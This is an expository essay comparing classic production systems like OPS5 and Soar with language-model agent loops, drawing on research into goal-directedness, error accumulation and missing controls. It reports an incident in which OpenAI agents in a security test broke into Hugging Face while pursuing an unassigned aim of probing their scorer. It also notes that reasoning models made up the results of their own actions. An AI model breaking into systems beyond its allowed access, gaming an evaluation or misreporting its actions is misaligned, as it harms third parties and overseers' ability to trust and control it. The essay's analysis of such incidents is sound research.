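Developers had already used language models to choose a robot's actions when *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual form of this loop, in which the model writes "thoughts" between actions. An agent uses its context to choose from a set of actions A, and ReAct enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is the set of all possible texts. A thought doesn't change the outside world or return an observation. It only lengthens the next context, like an OPS5 rule that only adds an element to working memory.

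The first tests in "ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models" used PaLM-540B, a Google model, with its weights unchanged. The context included a few worked examples, and the model could search Wikipedia, look up a phrase on a page, or finish with an answer. The tasks were to answer questions from HotpotQA, which require at least two Wikipedia passages, and to check claims from Fever.

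| Method | HotpotQA, % correct | Fever, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Thoughts only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| Both (ReAct) | 27.4 | 60.9 |

Adding thoughts to actions raised scores by about two points on each benchmark, though on HotpotQA the model did better without any actions. The gains were larger on tasks with more steps. ReAct's success rate exceeded that of systems trained specifically for such tasks by 34 percentage points in a text game about household chores and by 10 points in a simulated online shop.

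*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the thoughts caused these gains. It attributes them to a close resemblance between the worked examples and the task, and reports that changes as small as substituting synonyms in the examples could disrupt the method. This serious objection applies less directly to Codex, since Bolin lists no worked examples among the items in its context.

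*Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2025) calls ReAct a foundational approach. It matches ReAct to the pattern of observing, deciding and acting found in Soar and other architectures, except that ReAct has no explicit step for committing to a choice.

### A model as a set of productions

Sumers and colleagues base their analogy on Post's string rewriting. If X is the text in the context and Y is a continuation, a call to the model carries out the production X → X Y. The same X has many such productions, one for each possible continuation. The model gives each a probability, P(Y | X), and a call samples one of them. Tool use can also be written as productions. For a question Q, a Wikipedia lookup might first add an observation O (Q → Q O), and the model might then add an answer A (Q O → Q O A).

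This notation describes a model's input and output but little of what happens in between. One OPS5 rule, such as find-colored-block, covers many situations, whereas a production of the form X → X Y applies to a single text, and adding a comma to that text requires another production. A model usually treats the two texts alike, but the notation doesn't show how. In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) define a language model as a function from a text to a probability distribution over texts, which avoids suggesting separate rules.

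| Part | OPS5 program | Agent loop like Codex's |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | elements that rules add, change and delete | a context that mostly grows, plus files that tools can read |
| Rules | if-then statements written by a programmer | the model's weights, guided by instructions in the context |
| Matching | compares all rules with memory and lists the matches | no separate step; the network processes the context |
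| Selection | refraction, recency, specificity | sampling, one token at a time |
| Action | the interpreter does what the chosen rule says | the model writes text, and the harness runs any tool request in it |
| Learning | only if a rule builds another rule | usually no change to the weights during a run; some agents save notes or code |
| Starting | a user loads memory and starts the interpreter | a user sends a message, or a timer goes off |
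| Stopping | no unfired instantiation remains | the model returns a message without a tool request, or the harness reaches a limit |

Memory and action match fairly well, but learning varies a great deal between agents. Wray and colleagues describe Voyager, which plays Minecraft and saves programs the model has written so that it can reuse them. Reflexion stores written reflections on its failed attempts, which help when it retries the same task but do little for other tasks. ExpeL draws more general lessons from its attempts, but only in a separate training stage. Soar's chunking produces general rules automatically while Soar works, and Wray and colleagues found no agent that does quite the same with stored text.

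### Several jobs in one call

The OPS5 interpreter makes a list of every available match before it chooses one. A language model makes no such list of actions and chooses only the next token each time. For a response of k tokens, the probability of the whole is:

P(y₁ … yₖ | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | X y₁) × … × P(yₖ | X y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

A call is therefore a loop inside the agent loop, and each sampled token affects all the later ones. Matching, selection and much of the action happen together, and the model may choose a command only gradually, over hundreds of tokens. This is especially true of models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which, as Liu and colleagues note, were trained with reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning. Such a model might compare several places for the README diagram before requesting a command.

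In this respect a call is more like a decision in Soar than a firing in OPS5. But Soar's fixed procedure computes the choice from separate preferences, whereas the reasoning in an agent loop is text that makes some later tokens more probable. If the reasoning supports one command but the model then outputs a request for another, the harness runs the requested one.

Developers can separate these steps again by using more model calls. Sumers and colleagues classify ReAct as an agent that only proposes actions, while Tree of Thoughts proposes several candidates, evaluates them and selects among them.

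### A formal link to string rewriting

Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, make the connection with Post exact using a Lag system, a variation on Post's work that Wang published in 1963. A Lag system reads the first few symbols of a string, finds the rule for them, adds that rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. It then repeats these steps on the new string.

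In a small made-up example, a system reads two symbols at a time. M is a marker, 0 is an empty place, and the three rules are 00 → 0, 0M → M and M0 → 0.

| Step | String | Symbols read | Symbol added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 0 M 0 | 0 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 M 0 0 | 0 M | M |
| 3 | M 0 0 M | M 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 0 M 0 | 0 0 | 0 |
| Result | 0 M 0 0 | | |

After four steps the system has replaced every symbol once, and the marker has moved from third place to second. No rule includes the marker's position or the number of steps taken. Schuurmans and colleagues use rules of this general kind to make the string behave like the tape of a Turing machine, with a marker showing the machine's position on the tape. The method is very slow. On a string of n symbols, one move to the left takes 2n steps, and an ordinary move to the right takes n(n − 1)² + 3n. For 100 symbols, those are 200 and 980,400 steps.

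They applied this construction to a small universal Turing machine (one that can simulate any other) and obtained a Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. They then wrote a prompt containing all the rules and gave it to Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 along with two symbols at a time. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero so that the same input always gave the same output. The model produced the correct output for every rule. A simple loop around this fixed model can therefore carry out any computation, given enough time and an unlimited string.

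In Schuurmans and colleagues' system, the model receives a set of rules and two symbols from the front of a long string, while Codex sends its model the whole conversation. Schuurmans and colleagues also had to let the model add two symbols instead of one for 16 of the rules, because otherwise the string could never get longer and the system would not be universal.

They also prove, in the other direction, that for any model with a fixed context length and no randomness, there is a Lag system that does exactly the same thing, with one rule for each possible context. In this sense, such a model is a production system. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context of only ten tokens would need 10⁵⁰ rules, far too many for anyone to write out, let alone read to find out why the model did something.

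### What universality leaves open about goals

In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) repeated the test on a Llama 4 model with a shorter system of 1,857 rules. They then tried untrained networks with random weights. They kept the weights fixed and trained only a codebook, which translates the Lag system's symbols into inputs for the network and its outputs back into symbols. Above a certain size, which depended on the type of network, they could find a codebook that made the network carry out every rule. They conclude that a model has its computational power before training, and that training makes it possible to program the model in ordinary language.

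A random network is therefore as universal as Gemini, yet nobody would say that it wants anything. A universal system can run R1, but it can also run a program that prints zeros forever. The result shows what a suitable prompt or codebook could make the system do, but whether the system has goals depends on what it tends to do. The thermostat with a stored temperature range also shows that a system can pursue a goal without being universal.

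The proofs refute the argument that a language model could never carry out a long procedure because it is a fixed component with no memory of its own. Markov's ranked rules had already refuted the same argument for production systems.

### Weights and sampling

In OPS5, a user can trace any result to the rule that produced it and read that rule's conditions. An agent's developer can record every context and response, but these records don't show how the weights produced each response from its context. Sumers and colleagues regard this opacity as the main disadvantage of language models compared with production systems.

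Some of the memory is also unreadable to the harness, and OPS5 has no equivalent. In Bolin's example, the harness receives the model's reasoning as a short summary and an encrypted block that only OpenAI's servers can decrypt. The harness sends the block back with the next call so that the model can use it.

Sampling makes the loop harder to predict, because one unlikely token early in a run may change the command, its output and so the context for every later call. But ACT-R's choice between rules is also noisy, and a developer can reduce the randomness of sampling with a setting, as Schuurmans and colleagues did. Opacity is the more important of these two differences, because rules would still be readable if the choice among them were random.

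### A memory that mostly grows

OPS5 rules can delete elements from working memory as easily as they add them. Codex's harness avoids changing anything already in the context, because OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier computation only for the text before the first change. If the harness adds only to the end, the computation needed to run the model grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of with its square. The Rete algorithm also relies on little changing between cycles, but it can handle a deletion anywhere in memory.

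The context can therefore contain statements that are no longer true. If the current folder changes during a run, the harness adds a message with the new folder and leaves the old message in place. The model has to use their order to tell which one is current. In OPS5, modifying the folder element would remove the old version. Similarly, if an agent prints a README and later edits it, the old text stays in the context.

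A context can't grow forever, so Codex eventually replaces it with a condensed version. At first, the model wrote a summary when the user asked for one. Codex now condenses the context automatically, and the replacement includes an encrypted item, so the user can't check everything it keeps. In OPS5, by contrast, the programmer chooses which elements to delete.

### Training on whole sequences

The last difference probably matters most for the question of goals. An OPS5 goal works through an element in memory and the rules that test for it, and someone wrote both. A model may also have tendencies that nobody wrote down.

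Another experiment by Yao and colleagues shows how such tendencies can get into the weights. They collected 3,000 runs in which ReAct had found the right answer and trained two smaller versions of PaLM to reproduce them, including the thoughts and actions, from the question alone. Before this training, with only worked examples in the context, the small models did worse with ReAct than with any of the three other methods tested. Afterwards ReAct was the best of the four on HotpotQA, and the trained model with 8 billion weights did better with it than a 62-billion-weight model without this training did with any of the methods.

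Liu and colleagues say that most agents use prompts to direct a model that already follows instructions, but some developers train the model further, including by reinforcement learning. If the reward depends on the outcome of a whole run, training can strengthen an early step because of what happened many steps later. Rewards in ACT-R work similarly, but they change a number attached to a readable rule, whereas training a language model spreads the change over its weights.

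This makes it harder to find out what a goal contributes by removing it. Without its store goal, the OPS5 program leaves the block alone. If someone deletes only the request from Codex's context, the model will still return something, perhaps a question for the user or a command that lists the project's files. The output depends on the remaining instructions and on the model's training. Some of that training may act like the numbers 70 and 72 in the thermostat's rules, but nobody can look up the equivalent values in the model.

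### Stopping, and starting again on a timer

A language model can't run out of matches and halt as an OPS5 program does, because it gives probabilities for the next token after any text. In Codex, the model has to end the run itself. R1's closing rules fired only as a last resort, but a model can write its closing message too early or keep requesting tools after the work is done. Yao and colleagues report that ReAct sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. In one version, the software switched to another method if there was no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA or five on Fever.

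Once Codex has stopped, it waits for the user. Other harnesses can restart the loop on a timer. The documentation for OpenClaw, a program that runs agents, describes a "heartbeat" that calls the model every 30 minutes by default so that the model can report anything that needs attention. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a command that lets a user schedule a recurring instruction, such as checking a deployment every ten minutes. If the agent is idle when the instruction is due, the harness adds it to the conversation as an ordinary user message.

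These timers do the same job as a person who adds an element and restarts the program at an OPS5 terminal. A clock could also do this in OPS5. Refraction would not stop a rule from firing on each new element, even one with the same contents as an earlier element.

*Simulating Human Cognition* (Su, 2026) proposes a more ambitious heartbeat. Su objects that most agents think only when a user gives them a task or something goes wrong. At every tick, the proposed scheduler checks the pending tasks, the available resources and any new input, then picks an activity, such as carrying out a task, recalling an experience or analysing a failure. If nothing needs attention, the system may enter a "dream mode", in which it reorganizes its memories, simulates variations on past events and sets itself goals, such as getting better at a certain type of problem.

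Such a system would no longer need a user to start each piece of work. Its scheduler would still be reactive in the way an OPS5 rule is, because it would select an activity from the information it received at each tick. Its actions would depend on a stored history, as in the older systems, and the clock would determine only when it checked that history.

The self-set goals are less independent than they sound, because Su's scheduler learns from a reward that combines success in the outside world with measures such as how well the system solves new problems. A goal of getting better at a type of problem serves that reward, so it is a subgoal, though nobody listed it in advance. But the proposal also lets the system evaluate its own results and adopt new objectives, and after many rounds it could be difficult to tell which goals still came from the designer.

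## Can language model calls that each only react reach a distant goal?

An agent like Codex sends the model its whole history with every call, so when it finishes a long job, it is hard to tell how much the model could have done by only reacting at each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that gives the model almost none of the history. MAKER solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, using separate calls for each of the 1,048,575 moves, and every move was correct.

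The puzzle has three pegs, with a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of D disks takes at least 2^D − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that minimum.

### What each call saw

Every call received the rules of the puzzle, the goal of moving the stack to the third peg, the previous move, the current positions of the disks, and a procedure. In paraphrase, the procedure was:

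- If the previous move did not move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise (first to second, second to third, third to first).
- If it did, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The model returned a move and the positions that would result. The harness copied both into the next call, threw away the model's reasoning, and stopped after the required number of moves.

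This experiment is the closest to a production system of the language model experiments described here. The positions and the previous move are the working memory, and the procedure is a pair of if-then rules that an OPS5 programmer could write as a short program that would never make a mistake.

Meyerson and colleagues supplied the procedure in the prompt, though they note that it is also the one models most often suggest when not given one. They wanted to test execution, the ability to follow clear instructions, separately from the insight needed to find a strategy. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), published by Cognizant, whose lab built MAKER, calls the result "flawless execution of a known plan". *LEAD* (2026) uses a similar arrangement as a baseline on Towers of Hanoi and another puzzle, also with the optimal strategy in the prompt.

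### Three votes for every move

Suppose each step in a chain succeeds independently with probability p, and one error ruins the result. A chain of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99.9 percent accuracy per step, a 1,000-step chain has about a 37 percent chance of success. For the 20-disk puzzle, the chance is less than 1 in 10^455.

MAKER used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that made roughly one error in a thousand moves when its responses were short. To get around the arithmetic, the harness put the same question to the model several times and accepted the first answer that led every other answer by k votes. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to a single alternative. The correct answer then wins with probability:

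P(correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For p = 0.999, this gives:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong decision on one move | Chance that all 1,048,575 decisions are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically none |
| 2 | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

MAKER required a lead of three votes, so it needed more than 3.1 million calls. If each call makes one move, the expected cost for n moves grows in proportion to n × ln n, only slightly faster than n itself. The cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, because calls then vote for the same answer only if their whole sequences match. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, asking for 10,000 moves per call at this accuracy would cost over ten thousand times as much as asking for one.

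The formula also assumes that errors in votes on the same move are independent. In two trial runs on 10,000 sampled moves, the model got no move wrong both times. In the full run, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason. One needed 18 rounds of voting because in some responses the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, and so put disk 13 on a peg whose top disk was disk 2. The harness reduced such shared errors by discarding any response that exceeded 750 tokens or broke the required format.

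None of these checks compared the position with the goal or tested whether a move was legal. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes the voting as random redundancy and contrasts it with deterministic logical checks.

### Where the direction came from

MAKER supports the claim that pursuit can emerge, in the sense that no single call contains the course of action. It doesn't support the stronger claims that subgoals or final goals can emerge. People often solve this puzzle with subgoals, such as clearing the 19 smaller disks off the largest one, but the supplied procedure has none, and the researchers set the final goal.

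Even if this counts as pursuing a goal, it is fragile. If there are only two disks, with the small one on the first peg and the large one on the second, and the large one has just moved, the procedure puts the small disk on the large one. That completes the tower on the wrong peg, and the next instruction requires a legal move of the large disk, which doesn't exist. The procedure works from the starting position but can't be relied on to reach the goal from a stray one. Pengi, by contrast, selected a new action when a bee knocked a block away. A model might detect the problem and depart from the procedure, but MAKER was designed to prevent errors rather than recover from them.

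The procedure never mentions the goal either. If someone changed "third peg" to "second peg" in the prompt and left the procedure alone, a model that followed the procedure would still build the tower on the third. Comparing that run with one that changed the goal and omitted the procedure would show how much the stated goal contributes. The actual experiment kept both fixed, so the procedure is the best explanation of why the moves led to the goal. Training enabled the model to follow the procedure, and the loop carried the position from call to call and made the result reliable.

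In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, the model itself came up with the subgoals for each run, although people had instructed it to look for them. Some calls split a problem into two simpler ones and a way to combine the answers, while others voted on the proposed splits and solutions. This is closer to a Soar agent that breaks down an operator in a substate. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95 percent of those with six-digit numbers.

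### Errors that lead to more errors

In MAKER, earlier mistakes affect a call only through their effect on the disks. Most agent loops leave the mistakes in the context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studies the effect of this with a task that requires no planning. The model gets a list of 100 five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total.

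If accuracy were constant and independent, the number of steps at which the chance of a flawless run falls to s would be:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that is 99 percent accurate at each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 percent, that rises to 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the run ten times as long. These figures assume constant accuracy, which the models Sinha and colleagues tested did not maintain. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

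The cause could be the length of the context or the mistakes in it. To separate these, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect. As the share of planted errors rose, accuracy fell, even in larger models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since another wrong answer is a likely continuation after many wrong answers.

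Self-conditioning breaks the independence assumption by making errors more likely after the first one. It doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, which depends only on how accurate the model is when its history contains no errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is 99.9 percent accurate until it makes an error and 90 percent accurate from then on. It still completes 1,000 steps without an error 37 percent of the time, but it averages about 37 errors per run, compared with 1 if its accuracy had stayed at 99.9 percent. In the Hanoi puzzle this makes little difference, because one error is enough to ruin the solution. In programming, where an agent can often repair a mistake, the added errors could determine whether it recovers.

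Some models avoided the problem. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The training may have made the models less inclined to continue patterns in the context, or the loop may have let them treat each turn afresh by removing their earlier reasoning from the context. Running the same models with that reasoning left in would help distinguish between these explanations.

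The loop clearly matters for models without this training, which lasted longer when the harness kept only the most recent turns. This works for a running total, where the model needs only the last total, but it would fail on a task that depends on information from much earlier. Majority voting helped only slightly when Sinha and colleagues tried it on Google's Gemma3 12B. MAKER's votes were mostly independent, whereas a model that answers several times from the same flawed history may repeat the same error.

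Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks to see whether self-conditioning also occurs in ordinary agent work. They judged that something similar occurred in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA, 33 percent on WebShop and 48 percent on ALFWorld. These figures are rough because the researchers had to decide from descriptions which failures counted. The controlled experiment is better evidence, but it tested only addition, so it doesn't show how often self-conditioning matters in other tasks.

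### How much of its ability does a model use?

A model can fail at a long task because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use one it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measure it as:

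GD = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score)

A goal-directedness of 1 means that the model used all its relevant ability, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 centimetres, and the model's measuring skill would allow an average of 18. If the model actually averages 17, its goal-directedness is 2/3. A model with poor measuring skill can still score 1 if it does as well as that skill permits.

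To estimate the score a model would get if it fully used its abilities, the researchers tested each part of a task separately and simulated an agent that combined the parts. For the tower, they recorded a model's errors when it only had to estimate a block's height. They then simulated an agent that made errors of that size and always chose the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

There were four tasks, each with three to five simulated blocks:

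- build the tallest tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gives noisy readings
- divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible
- do the same and also build the towers, while the software randomly altered some actions and inserted irrelevant passages from Wikipedia
- do all of this without being given the heights

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash coming closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most of them then built worse towers than they could have. A longer context did not explain the drop.

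The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Since they all had the same prompts and loop, the differences must come from the models themselves, including their training. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" did improve its performance on the first task, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it, but encouragement didn't close the gap between models.

This comparison is useful for measuring how strongly a model pursues a goal, but it doesn't show where goals come from. Everitt and colleagues measured only pursuit of the goal given in the prompt. Developers may also have trained a model to keep its answers short, which would conflict with taking many measurements. A low score could then reflect that second goal rather than weak pursuit of the first. The measure also assumes that a model uses its abilities more fully on a small task than on a large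 one. The models in the study are now old, and the researchers had to leave out reasoning models because they often made up the results of their own actions.

### Looking inside the network

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested a language model's behaviour and examined its internal activity. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to walk through simple mazes to a goal square, one step at a time. The model could see the whole maze. It chose an optimal step less often in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls.

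Rotating or mirroring a maze, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference to performance. This covers part of the earlier test of starting point and change, because the agent went to the new goal without any retraining. In every run where a locked door blocked the way, the model completed the subgoal of fetching the key and then reached the goal.

When there was no door to open, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal steps were towards the key. In another maze, a useless key lay on one of two equally short routes. The model reached the goal in 71.4 percent of runs with the key present and 75.5 percent without it.

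Arghal and colleagues compared mazes with and without a key, which shows that the key had an effect but not why. The model may have acquired a goal of collecting keys, but the effect could also come from the prompt, which explained what keys were for, or from the training data, which contains a lot of text about keys. Replacing the key with an unfamiliar symbol that had the same explanation would test the influence of training, and keeping the key but removing the explanation would test the influence of the prompt.

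The researchers then trained probes, small programs that recover specific information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and some of the agent's upcoming steps. The model's activity held more information about the layout and later steps before it reasoned in text, and more about the next step afterwards. The model's choices were broadly consistent with the map, even where the map was wrong.

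A language model call that keeps nothing after it ends can still contain a plan for several steps while it runs, which no OPS5 rule does. This is some evidence against the view that the loop explains all of the agent's behaviour, but a probe can recover information that the network doesn't use. A stronger test would be to change the encoded position of the goal and check whether the agent walks to the new place.

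Internal evidence also helps when a system acts as its goal requires but for some other reason, which is a problem for behavioural measures. Arghal and colleagues cite further objections from *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), including that these measures have trouble with vaguely specified goals and with several agents acting together.

### An aim that nobody assigned

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents had set out to understand how the test's scorer worked, a goal nobody had assigned them.

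METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, based this account on a short investigation at OpenAI, so the agent's motive is inferred. The agent's aim may also have served its assigned goal, because understanding a scorer can help an agent get a better score. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that agents can develop subgoals than that they can develop a final goal.

It also leaves open whether the loop, the prompt or the training was responsible. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether particular reinforcement learning runs strengthened the misbehaviour. Researchers could test this by putting versions of the model from before and after such a run into the same loop, with the same prompt, in a sealed environment. If only the later version focused on the scorer, the training would be the likely cause. If both did, researchers could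 then keep the model fixed and change the prompt, for instance by leaving out any mention of a score.

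## Which controls of the older systems do agent loops lack?

OPS5 and Soar impose some constraints on every program, regardless of its rules. For instance, OPS5 doesn't fire the same instantiation twice, and Soar withdraws a conclusion when the facts behind it change. An agent loop leaves most such constraints to the model unless a developer has added a check to the harness.

### Refraction and repeated steps

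Refraction stopped OPS5 from endlessly firing one rule on the same data, but language model agents often repeat themselves. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues (2025) annotated more than 1,600 runs of multi-agent systems from seven frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure, one of which is repeating a step.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) uses this classification and lists step repetition as the most common failure, at 15.7 percent. Failing to recognize that the task is complete accounts for 12.4 percent, and stopping too early for 6.2 percent. These are probably shares of all recorded failures, not of runs, because the paper also reports that Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps in 71 percent of its successful runs and 59 percent of its failed ones.

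Since successful runs contained repetition at least as often as failed ones, a harness that blocked every repeated command could do harm. A programming agent has good reason to rerun its tests after each change to the code. Refraction allows this kind of repetition, because a changed element has a new time tag and so forms a new instantiation. In OPS5, a rule's conditions show what it depends on, but a harness usually can't determine which files, settings or servers a command depends on, so it can't easily distinguish a useful repeat from a useless one.

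*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that step repetition, as Cemri and colleagues define it, requires a shared process and doesn't occur when each agent holds its own context. This can't be true of repetition in general, since ReAct used only one agent and still got stuck repeating its thoughts and actions.

Refraction would also fail to stop some loops. *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Model has not Succeeded* (2024) describes agents, built on models that are now old, that had to cross a map without colliding. In 77 percent of the failures, the agents began to oscillate within one area. Refraction would let them go back and forth indefinitely because every move changes an agent's position. To prevent this, a programmer would have to store the squares already visited and write a rule that avoids them.

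A harness can limit the number of steps, which stops a run that has gone on too long but does not keep a run from ending too early.

### Recency and the rewritten plan

Recency helped an OPS5 program stay on its current subtask. In an agent loop, the user's request keeps its position in the context while tool outputs accumulate after it. *Context engineering lessons from manus* (tianpan.co, 2026) explains that models attend more to the beginning and end of a context than to the middle, and that early goals may have almost no effect by step 30 of a 50-step task.

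The company Manus makes a general-purpose agent. In *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, Ji (2025) recalls that his team there first had to decide whether to train a model or build on existing models' ability to learn from context. A developer who doesn't train the model has to steer it largely through what the context contains. According to tianpan.co, Manus's agents keep a to-do list in a file and rewrite it at the end of the context at every step.

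An OPS5 programmer could do much the same by having a rule modify the goal element on every cycle, which would keep it the newest element in memory. The effect is certain in OPS5 because the interpreter compares time tags, whereas putting a plan at the end of a context only makes the model more likely to follow it. The model also writes the new list, so it may leave out an item or add one that nobody asked for.

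A company's use of this method is weak evidence that it works. Running the same agent with and without the list would be a better test. Manus may also have changed the practice, since *Context Engineering for AI Agents: Part 2* (2025) reports that by December 2025 its harness had changed from the one described in the original post.

### Commitment and reconsideration

In Soar, an operator stays selected until it is complete or the reasons for it no longer hold. Wray and colleagues find a similar pattern in belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures, in which a program stores what it believes, what it wants and what it has decided to do. The program generates candidates, commits to one, and later reconsiders whether to drop it, demote it to a candidate again, or reaffirm it. Commitment can keep an agent from changing course with every new piece of information, while reconsideration can keep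 it from persisting with something that has become impossible.

Wray and colleagues leave open whether ReAct, which lacks an explicit commitment step, would do better with one. They name reconsideration and knowledge compilation as two patterns that agent developers had not yet widely adopted. In knowledge compilation, a system saves the result of computationally intensive reasoning in a form it can reuse with little computation, as Soar does by chunking.

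They expect a language model alone to have difficulty reconsidering, because chat models tend to resist a major change of direction in what they are writing. Some harnesses move text in and out of the context to save space, which can indirectly redirect a model by removing earlier text. Developers can also ask the model to check its last answer, but the check is as unreliable as the answer and might need its own check, with no obvious place to stop.

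An agent's to-do list records what the agent has decided to do, but usually not when it should give up. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, argue that a stored task counts as a commitment in the BDI sense only if the system also records why the task remains active and which events permit the agent to continue, delegate or abandon it. They cite experimental systems that do part of this. Some combine a BDI controller with a language model. Another, a security system called Cognitive Control Architecture, compares the agent's actions with a graph of its intended ones and intervenes if they differ. Fan and Lan found no system that manages commitments from start to finish across different kinds of task.

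### Typed impasses and retries

Soar records the type of each impasse, so its rules can respond to each type differently. A basic agent loop just adds an error message to the context as more text. If a command fails, trying again may help if a server was briefly busy, but not if a file doesn't exist or the agent lacks permission. A model can often work out from the message whether to retry, but the loop doesn't require it to.

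Dao, Lam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Design Patterns* that ReAct lacks robust error recovery and warn that agents can get stuck in unproductive cycles. Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure how often this happens.

Fan and Lan list several systems that do more than retry. PALADIN classifies tool errors and looks up a suitable response. AgentDebugX looks for the cause of a failure and reruns the task. Shepherd can return to an earlier point in a run and try a different branch. Reflexion uses failed attempts to change what an agent does later. Fan and Lan found no system that connects all the parts of Soar's response: identifying the type of failure, working on it in a protected substate, returning a result and storing a rule that applies only under the right conditions.

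The connections matter because a partial version can do damage. In the blocks-world example, Soar tried moves on an internal copy of the blocks without moving the real ones. An agent that attempts a repair directly in the real files may change them before anyone has confirmed its diagnosis. It may also save a lesson from the failure without recording the conditions that made it true, and then apply it where those conditions don't hold.

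### Withdrawing outdated conclusions

Wray and colleagues treat "truth maintenance", Soar's automatic withdrawal of outdated conclusions, as a form of reconsideration. They cite *An Architectural Approach to Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2003) as one of their sources on how architectures implement reconsideration.

The context of an agent loop has no such mechanism. Suppose an agent finds that a network port is free, concludes that it can start a server there, and plans the next ten steps accordingly. If another program then takes the port, the conclusion and the plan stay in the context. The harness could delete old text, but the request at the start may still hold when a recent observation doesn't. To withdraw the right statements, the harness would need a record of which facts each one depends on, and ordinary text doesn't provide one.

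Developers can avoid part of the problem by keeping less in the context. tianpan.co recommends saving large tool outputs to disk and giving the agent only the location. If the agent rereads a file before using it, it gets the current contents, but any conclusions it has already drawn from the old contents remain in the context.

Sinha and colleagues made the closest measurement when they planted errors in the history and found that models became less accurate. Those errors were false from the start, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm comes from statements that were once true.

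### How much has already been rebuilt?

Fan and Lan compared ten older architectures with eight general software frameworks for agents and 42 more specialized systems, all available by 26 July 2026. They broke each mechanism down into parts such as the information it uses, what triggers it, what it controls and what it learns. They then coded how deeply a modern system implements it:

| Code | What the modern system has | Example |
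|---|---|---|
| D0 | a similar idea or label | something called "reflection" |
| D1 | a function with a similar role | an interface to a memory |
| D2 | explicit data and components | a stored record of an intention |
| D3 | a trigger that makes the system take the corresponding action | KnowNo asks for help when it is uncertain |
| D4 | experience changes how the system makes later choices | AgeMem learns how to manage its memory |

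A second code, from E1 to E4, describes how the modern system relates to the older architecture. E1 means that the modern developers explicitly drew on it, E2 that the structure matches, E3 that a different structure solves a comparable problem, and E4 that the two designs look alike but there is no evidence that one influenced the other. The two codes are separate because developers can cite Soar but copy very little of it, or rebuild one of its mechanisms without any known influence from it.

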